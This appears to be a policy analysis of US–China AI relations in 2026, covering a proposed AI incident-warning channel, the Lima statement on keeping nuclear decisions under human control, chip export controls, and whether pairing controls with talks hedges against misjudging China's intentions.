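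For the channel to work, a company would first have to notice the incident and report it to its own government. That government would then compare the report with an agreed threshold, and technical staff would pass a warning to their counterparts. Because this depends on company reports, Triolo thinks both countries need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. China has no comprehensive AI law yet. A California state senator told Yuyuan Tantian that the US federal government might move slowly and that his state could go first.

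Almost every detail of that sequence is still open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The main gaps are these:

- **Triggers.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents in research.
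- **Who answers.** Triolo suggests the existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sisson thinks that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.
- **What to share.** A useful warning may reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects such information.
- **Failure to report.** Yuyuan Tantian argued that the governments need consequences for a side that does not give notice, as well as deadlines.

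The 1971 agreement had an easier threshold for notification, because a possible nuclear detonation is rare and hard to mistake for something else, whereas AI systems misbehave all the time. A low threshold for AI incidents would overwhelm staff with alerts, but with a high one the channel might go unused until a crisis has begun. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has urged the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident before anything else.

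China has also used silence as a diplomatic signal. After American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. In late 2024 it refused to meet him because it was angry over Taiwan. Triolo believes an incident channel could remain useful when tension is high. That would require Beijing to keep answering technical warnings while refusing other calls, which is a good reason to have engineers with standing instructions answer them.

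### What an unverifiable promise is worth

A government that is unsure about its rival would like to know whether the Lima statement tells it anything. The sceptical argument is fairly simple:

1. A promise helps to tell a hostile rival from a security-seeking one only if the hostile rival is less willing to make it.
2. A hostile rival has nearly as much reason as a security-seeking one to promise human control of nuclear decisions.
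3. Nobody can catch a state that breaks the promise, so making it falsely carries no later cost.
4. The promise therefore says almost nothing about which kind of rival has made it.

The premise about willingness is a weak form of Kydd's theory of costly signals, and it is hard to dispute. Trager's argument about words alone does not help here, because it rests mainly on the risk that threats will provoke the other side, and reassuring promises do not carry that risk.

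A promise that hostile and security-seeking states are almost equally likely to make is weak evidence of intent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is hostile at 50 percent, and thinks that 95 percent of security-seeking rivals would make the promise and 90 percent of hostile ones would. After hearing the promise, it should lower its estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.475), or about 49 percent. If the rival instead takes a step that 80 percent of security-seeking states would take and only 20 percent of hostile ones, the estimate falls to 20 percent. In the earlier example, diplomacy alone was the best policy when the chance of hostility was below about 22 percent, so the step would be just enough to justify that policy, but the promise would not.

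With the same numbers, a refusal would raise the estimate from 50 to 67 percent. A promise that is easy to make can therefore be worth asking for, because refusing it looks bad. In practice, even a refusal is ambiguous. China ignored the American invitation in May 2024 but accepted the principle six months later, and the United States voted against a UN text on human oversight that it largely followed at home.

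Whether the Lima statement reveals China's intentions depends on whether a hostile China would have made the same promise just as readily. Beijing did make a concession by discussing nuclear matters with Washington after breaking off arms control talks, but that concession would have been no harder for a hostile China. Leaders who plan a war want their own orders obeyed, and a ruler who distrusts his generals has little reason to trust a machine with his most dangerous weapons, so aggressive and frightened governments can both sincerely promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

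History supports the sceptics. On 3 January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a phrase Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in 1985. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher state of alert, so his signature had been poor evidence of restraint.

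Purchasing documents, defectors and leaks have revealed other military secrets and might reveal a system that launches without approval, so violations are not quite impossible to catch. But such a discovery would not show that a rival is hostile, because the states most tempted to automate retaliation are those that fear losing their leaders in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if the leadership was dead, though by most accounts officers still had to take the last step. Fear of an American first strike explains Perimeter better than any plan to start a war.

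The Lima statement should therefore barely change an American judgment of what China wants, or a Chinese judgment of what the United States wants. It can still be worth having, partly for the same reason that it reveals so little. If nearly every government prefers to keep control of its own nuclear weapons, nearly every government is likely to keep this promise. Each side can then be somewhat more confident that an unsupervised program will not launch the other's weapons. A state can want that reassurance about accidents from an enemy as much as from a friend.

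A statement also gives officials something to cite. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Camp and Bachman doubted in 2025 whether all of the Biden administration's directives on military AI would be carried out. A principle that China has also endorsed is somewhat harder to drop quietly, though the Lima statement, like the order, does not legally bind Trump. The 2022 declaration on nuclear war had a similar use. According to Sheridan, Chinese diplomats made sure that Xi and Putin's joint communiqué in May 2024 repeated its central phrase, at a time when Russian officials were talking casually about nuclear use. The declaration did not restrain Putin in Ukraine, but it gave China, his most important partner, a standard to cite that he had already accepted.

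The hope that Lima would lead to more detailed agreements has weaker support. Sun calls the Lima statement a solid foundation for the next stage, and he may be right that it made military AI easier to raise. But two years later neither government had publicly defined which steps in a nuclear decision people must control. The Shenzhen formula, if Bessent reported it correctly, covers more weapons but uses a looser verb. If the leaders extend the promise to new fields before officials have settled what it means for nuclear decisions, they will mainly produce more statements that each side can interpret as it likes.

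Such statements also carry some risk of harm. A government that took the Lima statement as proof of Chinese goodwill might relax forces it needs, and one that used it to answer critics at home might put off the harder work on warning systems. Neither has visibly happened so far. Talks should not weaken strength, and the Lima promise meets that test more easily than almost any arms agreement could because it required no weapons cuts or chip sales.

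The two governments could learn more about each other from the incident channel than from any declaration. A state that reports its own failure embarrasses itself and may expose a secret. The other side can sometimes check the report, because it may have found the intruder on its own network before the warning arrived. A year of prompt and accurate alerts would be modest evidence that the sender wants to avoid conflict, and silence about an intrusion the victim had already traced would count against the sender. A hostile government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a runaway model and ask for patience while the damage spread, so whoever answers would need enough access to logs and engineers to test the story.

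## Whether chip controls and AI talks form a hedge against misjudging China

Neither Washington nor Beijing has described its AI policy in terms of the Harmel Report, and no published work appears to apply the report by name to AI. None of the officials and analysts cited below has endorsed the comparison. The nearest published parallel is a Hoover Institution essay that draws lessons for China policy from Henry Kissinger, who directed much of American foreign policy under Nixon and Ford. Kissinger said détente meant embracing "both deterrence and coexistence, both containment and an effort to relax tensions". But he also practised linkage, offering Moscow things such as American technology in return for help with leaving Vietnam. Linkage is a bargain rather than a hedge, and Washington has been tempted to use chips in the same way.

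Like the Harmel Report, American policy is partly a compromise between factions. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* describes competing strategies, with the administration loosening controls on finished chips while Congress tries to tighten them. On 16 November 2026 Trump told reporters that some of his advisers did not want to insult China and others wanted to "do what you have to do". He added, "You can't say either is wrong or right." Such a compromise can still protect a country, but only if it happens to meet the four conditions.

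### What a lead in compute protects

The United States is far ahead of China in making AI chips. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow who wants tighter controls. The testimony also cites Institute for Progress estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

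The lead is smaller when measured by the compute each side can actually use. Feith cites an analysis that estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total compute. Chinese companies have also rented compute abroad.

How much this lead would help depends on what a hostile China did. If it tried to overtake the United States in advanced AI, a shortage of chips would limit how many large models it could train and how many users it could serve. If it attacked Taiwan, the outcome would depend mainly on American and Taiwanese forces, since a control already in place does not deter an attack. The lead's usefulness against a cyberattack falls between these two cases. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to soon match American ones in capabilities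 and risks. An attacker does not need the best model, and a better model helps a defender only if it uses the head start to repair vulnerable systems.

China may also be competing for something other than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to that goal. Chinese officials say they want specialised systems in factories, hospitals and offices. If they mean it, China could gain a great deal of economic and military power without training the most advanced model.

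Analysts and former officials disagree about how large a lead is enough. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues for selling more chips if AI far beyond human ability is still distant. Jake Sullivan, who sought the largest possible lead as Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to sell H200s "nuts". They disagree partly about how soon such systems will arrive, and evidence about China can't settle that. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study based on interviews with 33 former officials, found a similar gap in military policy, where the administration built up its forces without deciding "how much is enough?"

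The United States is weakest outside AI, in its supply of critical minerals. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, by US Geological Survey estimates, and it dominates the supply of rare earth magnets. Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who worked on Asia in the Obama White House, writes in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* that the Trump administration expects to close the gap in critical minerals within one to two years, while most Western and Chinese experts think it will take at least five. Europe's dependence on Russian gas showed how a rival can gain this kind of leverage even while the armed forces facing it grow stronger. The United States is therefore strong enough to stay ahead in making chips, but it cannot yet ignore what China could withhold in return.

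### What Washington has given up for good relations

Talks weaken a government's strength when it holds back measures it thinks it needs for fear of disrupting the talks. Something like this happened in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Scott Bessent pushed for months for tighter chip limits, but Trump's courtship of Xi and other advisers' doubts slowed him down. The rule on rented chips came out only hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia.

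The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department promised in early 2025 to replace Biden's Diffusion Rule but did nothing until November 2026, and that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. According to Feith, after the administration stopped enforcing the rule, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently also buy servers full of Blackwell chips, until officials issued guidance against it on 31 May 2026.

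Diplomacy was not the only cause of the delay. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured looser limits, and Nvidia had long argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology.

A clearer case of strength given up under pressure came in 2025. On 29 September the administration extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on the list. The change affected 20,000 more Chinese companies, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, citing Reuters. After Trump and Xi met in Busan a month later, Bessent said Washington would suspend the rule for a year in exchange for a pause in China's licensing of rare earth exports. Feith objects that the suspension let blacklisted companies keep buying through their affiliates.

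The H200 sales are more ambiguous. Bresnick warns that the tech détente may sacrifice long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. The National Interest (2025) called the sales proof that China could exert pressure as a peer, but doubted that they would fundamentally change its computing power. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the more than 2 million H200s that AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports Chinese buyers ordered. If 660,000 smuggled chips were a third of China's compute, the total was about 2 million H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so filling those orders would roughly double China's compute. But American licensing terms were strict and Beijing had approved no imports by June 2026, so Washington had accepted the sales in principle without yet losing much.

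Some conservatives defend these concessions as a "tactical détente" that buys time to strengthen military deterrence and reduce dependence on Chinese minerals. That would be a sound hedge if Washington used the time well. But ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* contrasts China's methodical work on its own chips with America's struggles with rare earths.

Washington made most of its concessions to preserve the trade truce and the friendship between the two presidents, and gave up very little for the AI talks. Neither the Geneva round nor the New York round led to any known change in a chip rule, and Bessent, who leads the talks, was also the official pressing hardest for the new restrictions. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling that cooperation on AI risks would not weaken controls.

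The AI talks would become risky for the United States if the two governments bargained over chips in them. The Carnegie Endowment calls one such arrangement "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese commitments to make AI safer. That exchange would be hard to balance because chips already delivered keep working for years, whereas China could abandon a safety commitment in a day, perhaps without anyone noticing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that China has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements and avoided the duties, so new agreements would bind the United States more than China. This argument is weaker if each side delivers in small stages that the other can check.

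American officials say that export controls are not negotiable. In September Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said the United States had taken national-security controls "off the table". Trump has been less firm. He suggested on Fox News in November that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Whether the controls defeat the talks

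Chip controls damaged the first US–China AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024. Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but the Chinese delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that the Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. The controls were probably not the only problem, since a delegation with more engineers might have found something else to discuss.

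Outside the AI talks, China has answered new controls with its own:

| Date | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and 140 additions to the trade blacklist | A ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| September–October 2025 | Extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries | Broader restrictions on critical minerals, which both governments then eased after Busan |
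| November 2026 | Limits on rented compute and on chips for five countries | A threat of countermeasures, followed by a longer pause in the 2024 ban |

The spiral model predicts this sequence, but both governments have so far stopped before it ran out of control. In 2025 they stopped because each had discovered how much the other could hurt it. Browne (2025) judged in *Why the US may have to sue for economic peace with China* that Washington was losing its "escalation dominance", the ability to win by raising the stakes.

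Chip controls and talks proceeded together in the third week of November 2026. Washington announced its chip rule on Monday the 16th. The next day China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated the presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures. On Wednesday Xi greeted Trump with a hug at Shenzhen airport. On Thursday the rule took effect and the leaders held talks that China called "positive and constructive", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two sides should keep disagreements they could not resolve at once from escalating. China's summary of the talks did not mention chips.

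Five days later, Beijing extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 10 January 2027, when other parts of the trade truce also expire. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause lapse, without announcing anything new. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

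One explanation for this patience is that chip controls now provoke China less. Kyle Chan of Brookings found it strange that export controls were missing from the public accounts of the September summit, because Xi had raised them regularly with Biden. He attributes their absence to China's growing confidence in its own chips. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026.

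Beijing's patience may also be temporary. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Beijing sees Trump as friendlier than his advisers. Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive, which a former CIA official called a huge victory for the Chinese. Beijing is also waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule. None of these reasons would hold under a new president or much harsher controls.

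The effect on the AI talks is harder to judge. If the November round did slip, either the chip rule or the approaching G20 summit could have disrupted it. The incident channel was already behind schedule. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China* reports that it was not operating in mid-November, before the rule came out.

Controls can also make Chinese officials doubt the purpose of American safety proposals. A column reposted by Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. This suspicion is reasonable from Beijing's perspective, because American officials have cited the dangers of AI to justify blacklists and chip controls. A proposal for stricter testing of Chinese models could look like one more restriction.

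Several experts would therefore keep chips out of the AI talks. Sun Chenghao has given this advice from the Chinese side. His proposal to extend the Lima principle to other nuclear powers, which AI Safety in China summarises, would not require changing chip rules. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) likewise recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls excluded and technical experts in both delegations.

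The advice is good but hard to follow. Remler expects Chinese officials to raise the controls whatever the Americans say, because the controls are the main obstacle to China's AI progress. Bessent and He Lifeng also handle trade, so they carry the chip dispute from one meeting to the next. Lower-level technical talks under different officials would make the separation easier to keep when trade relations worsen.

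### Correcting a mistake in time

NATO took about seven years to answer the Soviet SS-20 with new American missiles, but missiles changed little between 1976 and 1983. The United States took about four years, from October 2022 to November 2026, to restrict the renting of advanced chips abroad by Chinese companies. In that time Nvidia moved from the H100 to the much stronger Blackwell chips, and Chinese models went from well behind the leading American ones to fairly close.

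With the invented losses in this example, a government that reacts too late half the time should pair strength with diplomacy only if it thinks the chance that its rival is hostile is between 33 and 50 percent. If it corrects its mistakes promptly, the range is 22 to 80 percent. If AI shortens the time to react and governments stay as slow as before, the pairing depends much more on judging the rival correctly at the start, even though a hedge is supposed to make that unnecessary.

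Mistakes in either direction are also difficult to undo. If China turns out to be hostile, Washington can stop selling it chips but cannot recall the ones already sold. If the controls instead frighten a security-seeking China, Washington can lift them, but by then Chinese companies will have built a domestic supply chain and will have reason never to depend on Nvidia again. China can apply pressure faster, because a halt in its magnet exports affects factories within weeks.

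Intentions themselves may stay hidden for decades. Historians learned what the Politburo had feared in 1968 only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Chivvis and Hsia expect the definitive Chinese account of the Biden years to wait until scholars see internal records. Washington needs evidence that it can observe now and that a hostile China would be unlikely to produce. Much of what it has fails that test:

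- **Smuggling and chip purchases.** A frightened China and an aggressive one would both want American chips and both try to make their own.
- **Limits on its own models.** Beijing is moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. This would show fear of misuse, which an aggressive government can share.
- **The use of mineral exports.** So far Beijing has mostly used them to answer American tariffs and technology controls. Using them to force concessions over Taiwan, with no new American restriction to answer, would point to a rival that wants more than safety.
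- **Outside inspection.** If China let foreign evaluators test powerful models before release and accepted bad results, it would be taking a real risk. A government planning to use those models against the United States would be much less willing.

Once the incident channel works, accurate reports through it would also help. The third and fourth kinds of evidence are the most informative, but the third might arrive only in a crisis and neither government has offered the fourth. American conduct is equally poor evidence of Washington's intentions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says China is watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment", but a rule written to close a loophole looks much the same as one written to hold China down.

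### Allies, third countries and two presidents

NATO's members agreed to consult because Moscow might otherwise have dealt with them one at a time. The US–China talks include no allies. This has made them easier to arrange, since they don't need the approval of fifteen governments, but it leaves Washington's partners with no agreed way to object before it makes a concession. When Trump met the leaders of Japan, India and Australia in Manila on his way to Shenzhen, he announced a joint effort to spread AI in the region, with more than $85 million of investment, but this did not replace a promise to consult them on chips.

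The controls also affect countries outside the rivalry. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences because some chips sent there might end up serving China. NATO's forces protected the allies who paid for them, but the governments of these countries receive no defence guarantee in return. Washington has leverage over these governments, so they may well comply, but they also have reason to look for suppliers it does not control.

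Japan and the Netherlands matter even more, because they make much of the equipment for manufacturing chips. Feith complains that their companies still sell China machines, parts and servicing. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to align their controls with America's and, if necessary, apply American rules to their products. Each CoCom member could block a sale by refusing consent. An American law that applies to Dutch products gives the Dutch government no such role, so it is more likely to see the policy as imposed on it. Just Security reports that allies are already frustrated with inconsistent American chip policy.

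The Harmel Report also survived changes of government in every member state. Much of the present calm between the US and China, by contrast, depends on Trump and Xi, and Trump has two years left in office. In Shenzhen, he told Xi that their countries would always get along while the two of them were running things, The Straits Times reports.

### Controls first

Feith starts with evidence that compute is China's main weakness. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that they lack advanced chips. China has remained behind where allies have cooperated to restrict technology it could not replace, such as ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. Feith denies that controls caused China's drive for self-reliance, because China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. He thinks loosening chip controls would support that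 drive. He wants Congress to pass six bills, including one on smuggling and one on remote access.

This is the right policy if China is almost certainly hostile, and it protects best against the error that would be hardest to survive. But Feith takes Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls are working. They do show that the controls hurt, but a security-seeking rival would complain too, so they don't show which kind of rival China is. Feith also doesn't recommend talks, although even a hostile China could cause an accident that neither side wants. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary, which favours maximum pressure, adds a narrow dialogue to prevent such accidents.

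The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions whether compute is a strategic chokepoint and faults Washington think tanks for supporting chip controls uncritically. The shortages that Chinese executives describe suggest that compute is a chokepoint. The criticism of think tanks is fairer, since several estimates of Chinese compute come from organisations that favour strict controls.

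### Pairing

Biden officials believed that neither the United States nor China could defeat the other without catastrophe. They combined export controls, industrial subsidies and alliances with diplomacy that they did not regard as a concession. Chivvis and Hsia credit this approach with better crisis management, restored military contacts and renewed Chinese help against fentanyl, and conclude that the competition would have been more dangerous without it.

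That success came late, after diplomacy foundered in Biden's first two years, when he often described the rivalry as a struggle between democracy and autocracy. Former officials also have reason to judge their own strategy favorably, as Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge. The gains were mostly in areas where China could offer something without giving up much. On AI, the same approach produced one round of talks and the Lima statement.

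Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, came closest to the Harmel Report's reasoning when they called stability and "calculated firmness" two sides of the same strategy. They judged that China had goals hostile to American interests, but still recommended that Washington reject any absolute version of victory and accept the legitimacy of Communist Party rule. RAND published the study but has since withdrawn it for further review, so it carries less weight than a finished report would.

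Their proposal for technology would have each side step back from the most extreme efforts to undermine the other's progress. Supporters of pairing strength with dialogue disagree about such restraint. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with it, and so is Trump's claim at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". Supporters of the pairing still have to say which controls they would leave out.

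### Accommodation first

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, begins with the drawbacks of separation. Each government is moving toward blocking the other's AI models, although American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models and Chinese researchers use American ones. He proposes that a neutral body set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Independent auditors would test every model against these standards before release, including Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The two governments would start by only sharing information about risks.

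MacCarthy does not ask Washington to give up its chip controls in the talks, so his plan is safer than the label "accommodation" suggests. But auditors can test only the models they are given, so a hostile government could certify its public models and keep a more dangerous one for its own intelligence services. The plan would still reduce the danger from criminals and careless companies, whatever China's intentions.

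A Tsinghua CISS article makes the related argument that treating China exclusively as a rival leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks. Another CISS publication says the idea of an AI race makes any cooperation look like conceding an advantage, and recommends small practical steps over a grand bargain. Xiao (2026), in *Where is China-U.S. AI Relationship Headed?*, accepts that the two countries may never be partners in AI but argues that they share responsibility for avoiding systemic and even existential risk.

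These scholars seldom ask Beijing for an equally large change, and could hardly do so in public in the system they work in. But their practical proposals are modest. Washington would lose little by exchanging test methods or rehearsing a response to an AI accident, even if China proved hostile, as long as neither side learned how to build better weapons in the process.

### Support at home

Medeiros, writing before the midterm elections of November 2026, doubted that Trump's détente would last. He thought the two countries' interests diverged too much, and that years of deal-making would make Americans more anxious about falling behind. The result could be a "snapback" to a much tougher policy than before. Trump might turn hostile after a Republican defeat or decide that China was deceiving him, or Democrats might attack him for weakness.

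The Republicans did lose, and the new chip rule followed within two weeks. But the Huang scandal probably affected its timing more than the loss did, and Trump remained warm toward Xi. Still, the pressure Medeiros described is growing in Congress. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, GZERO Media expects legislators to add export controls to the annual defence bill, and the incoming Democratic majorities want stricter ones.

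A snapback would be the worst way to correct course. An election or a scandal would trigger it, so Beijing could not prevent it by behaving better. It might also bring harsher controls just as a security-seeking China was beginning to trust the talks. Kissinger had the opposite problem in 1975, when he complained that domestic disputes had deprived him of both the incentives to reward Soviet restraint and the means to resist Soviet moves in Angola. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress takes office.
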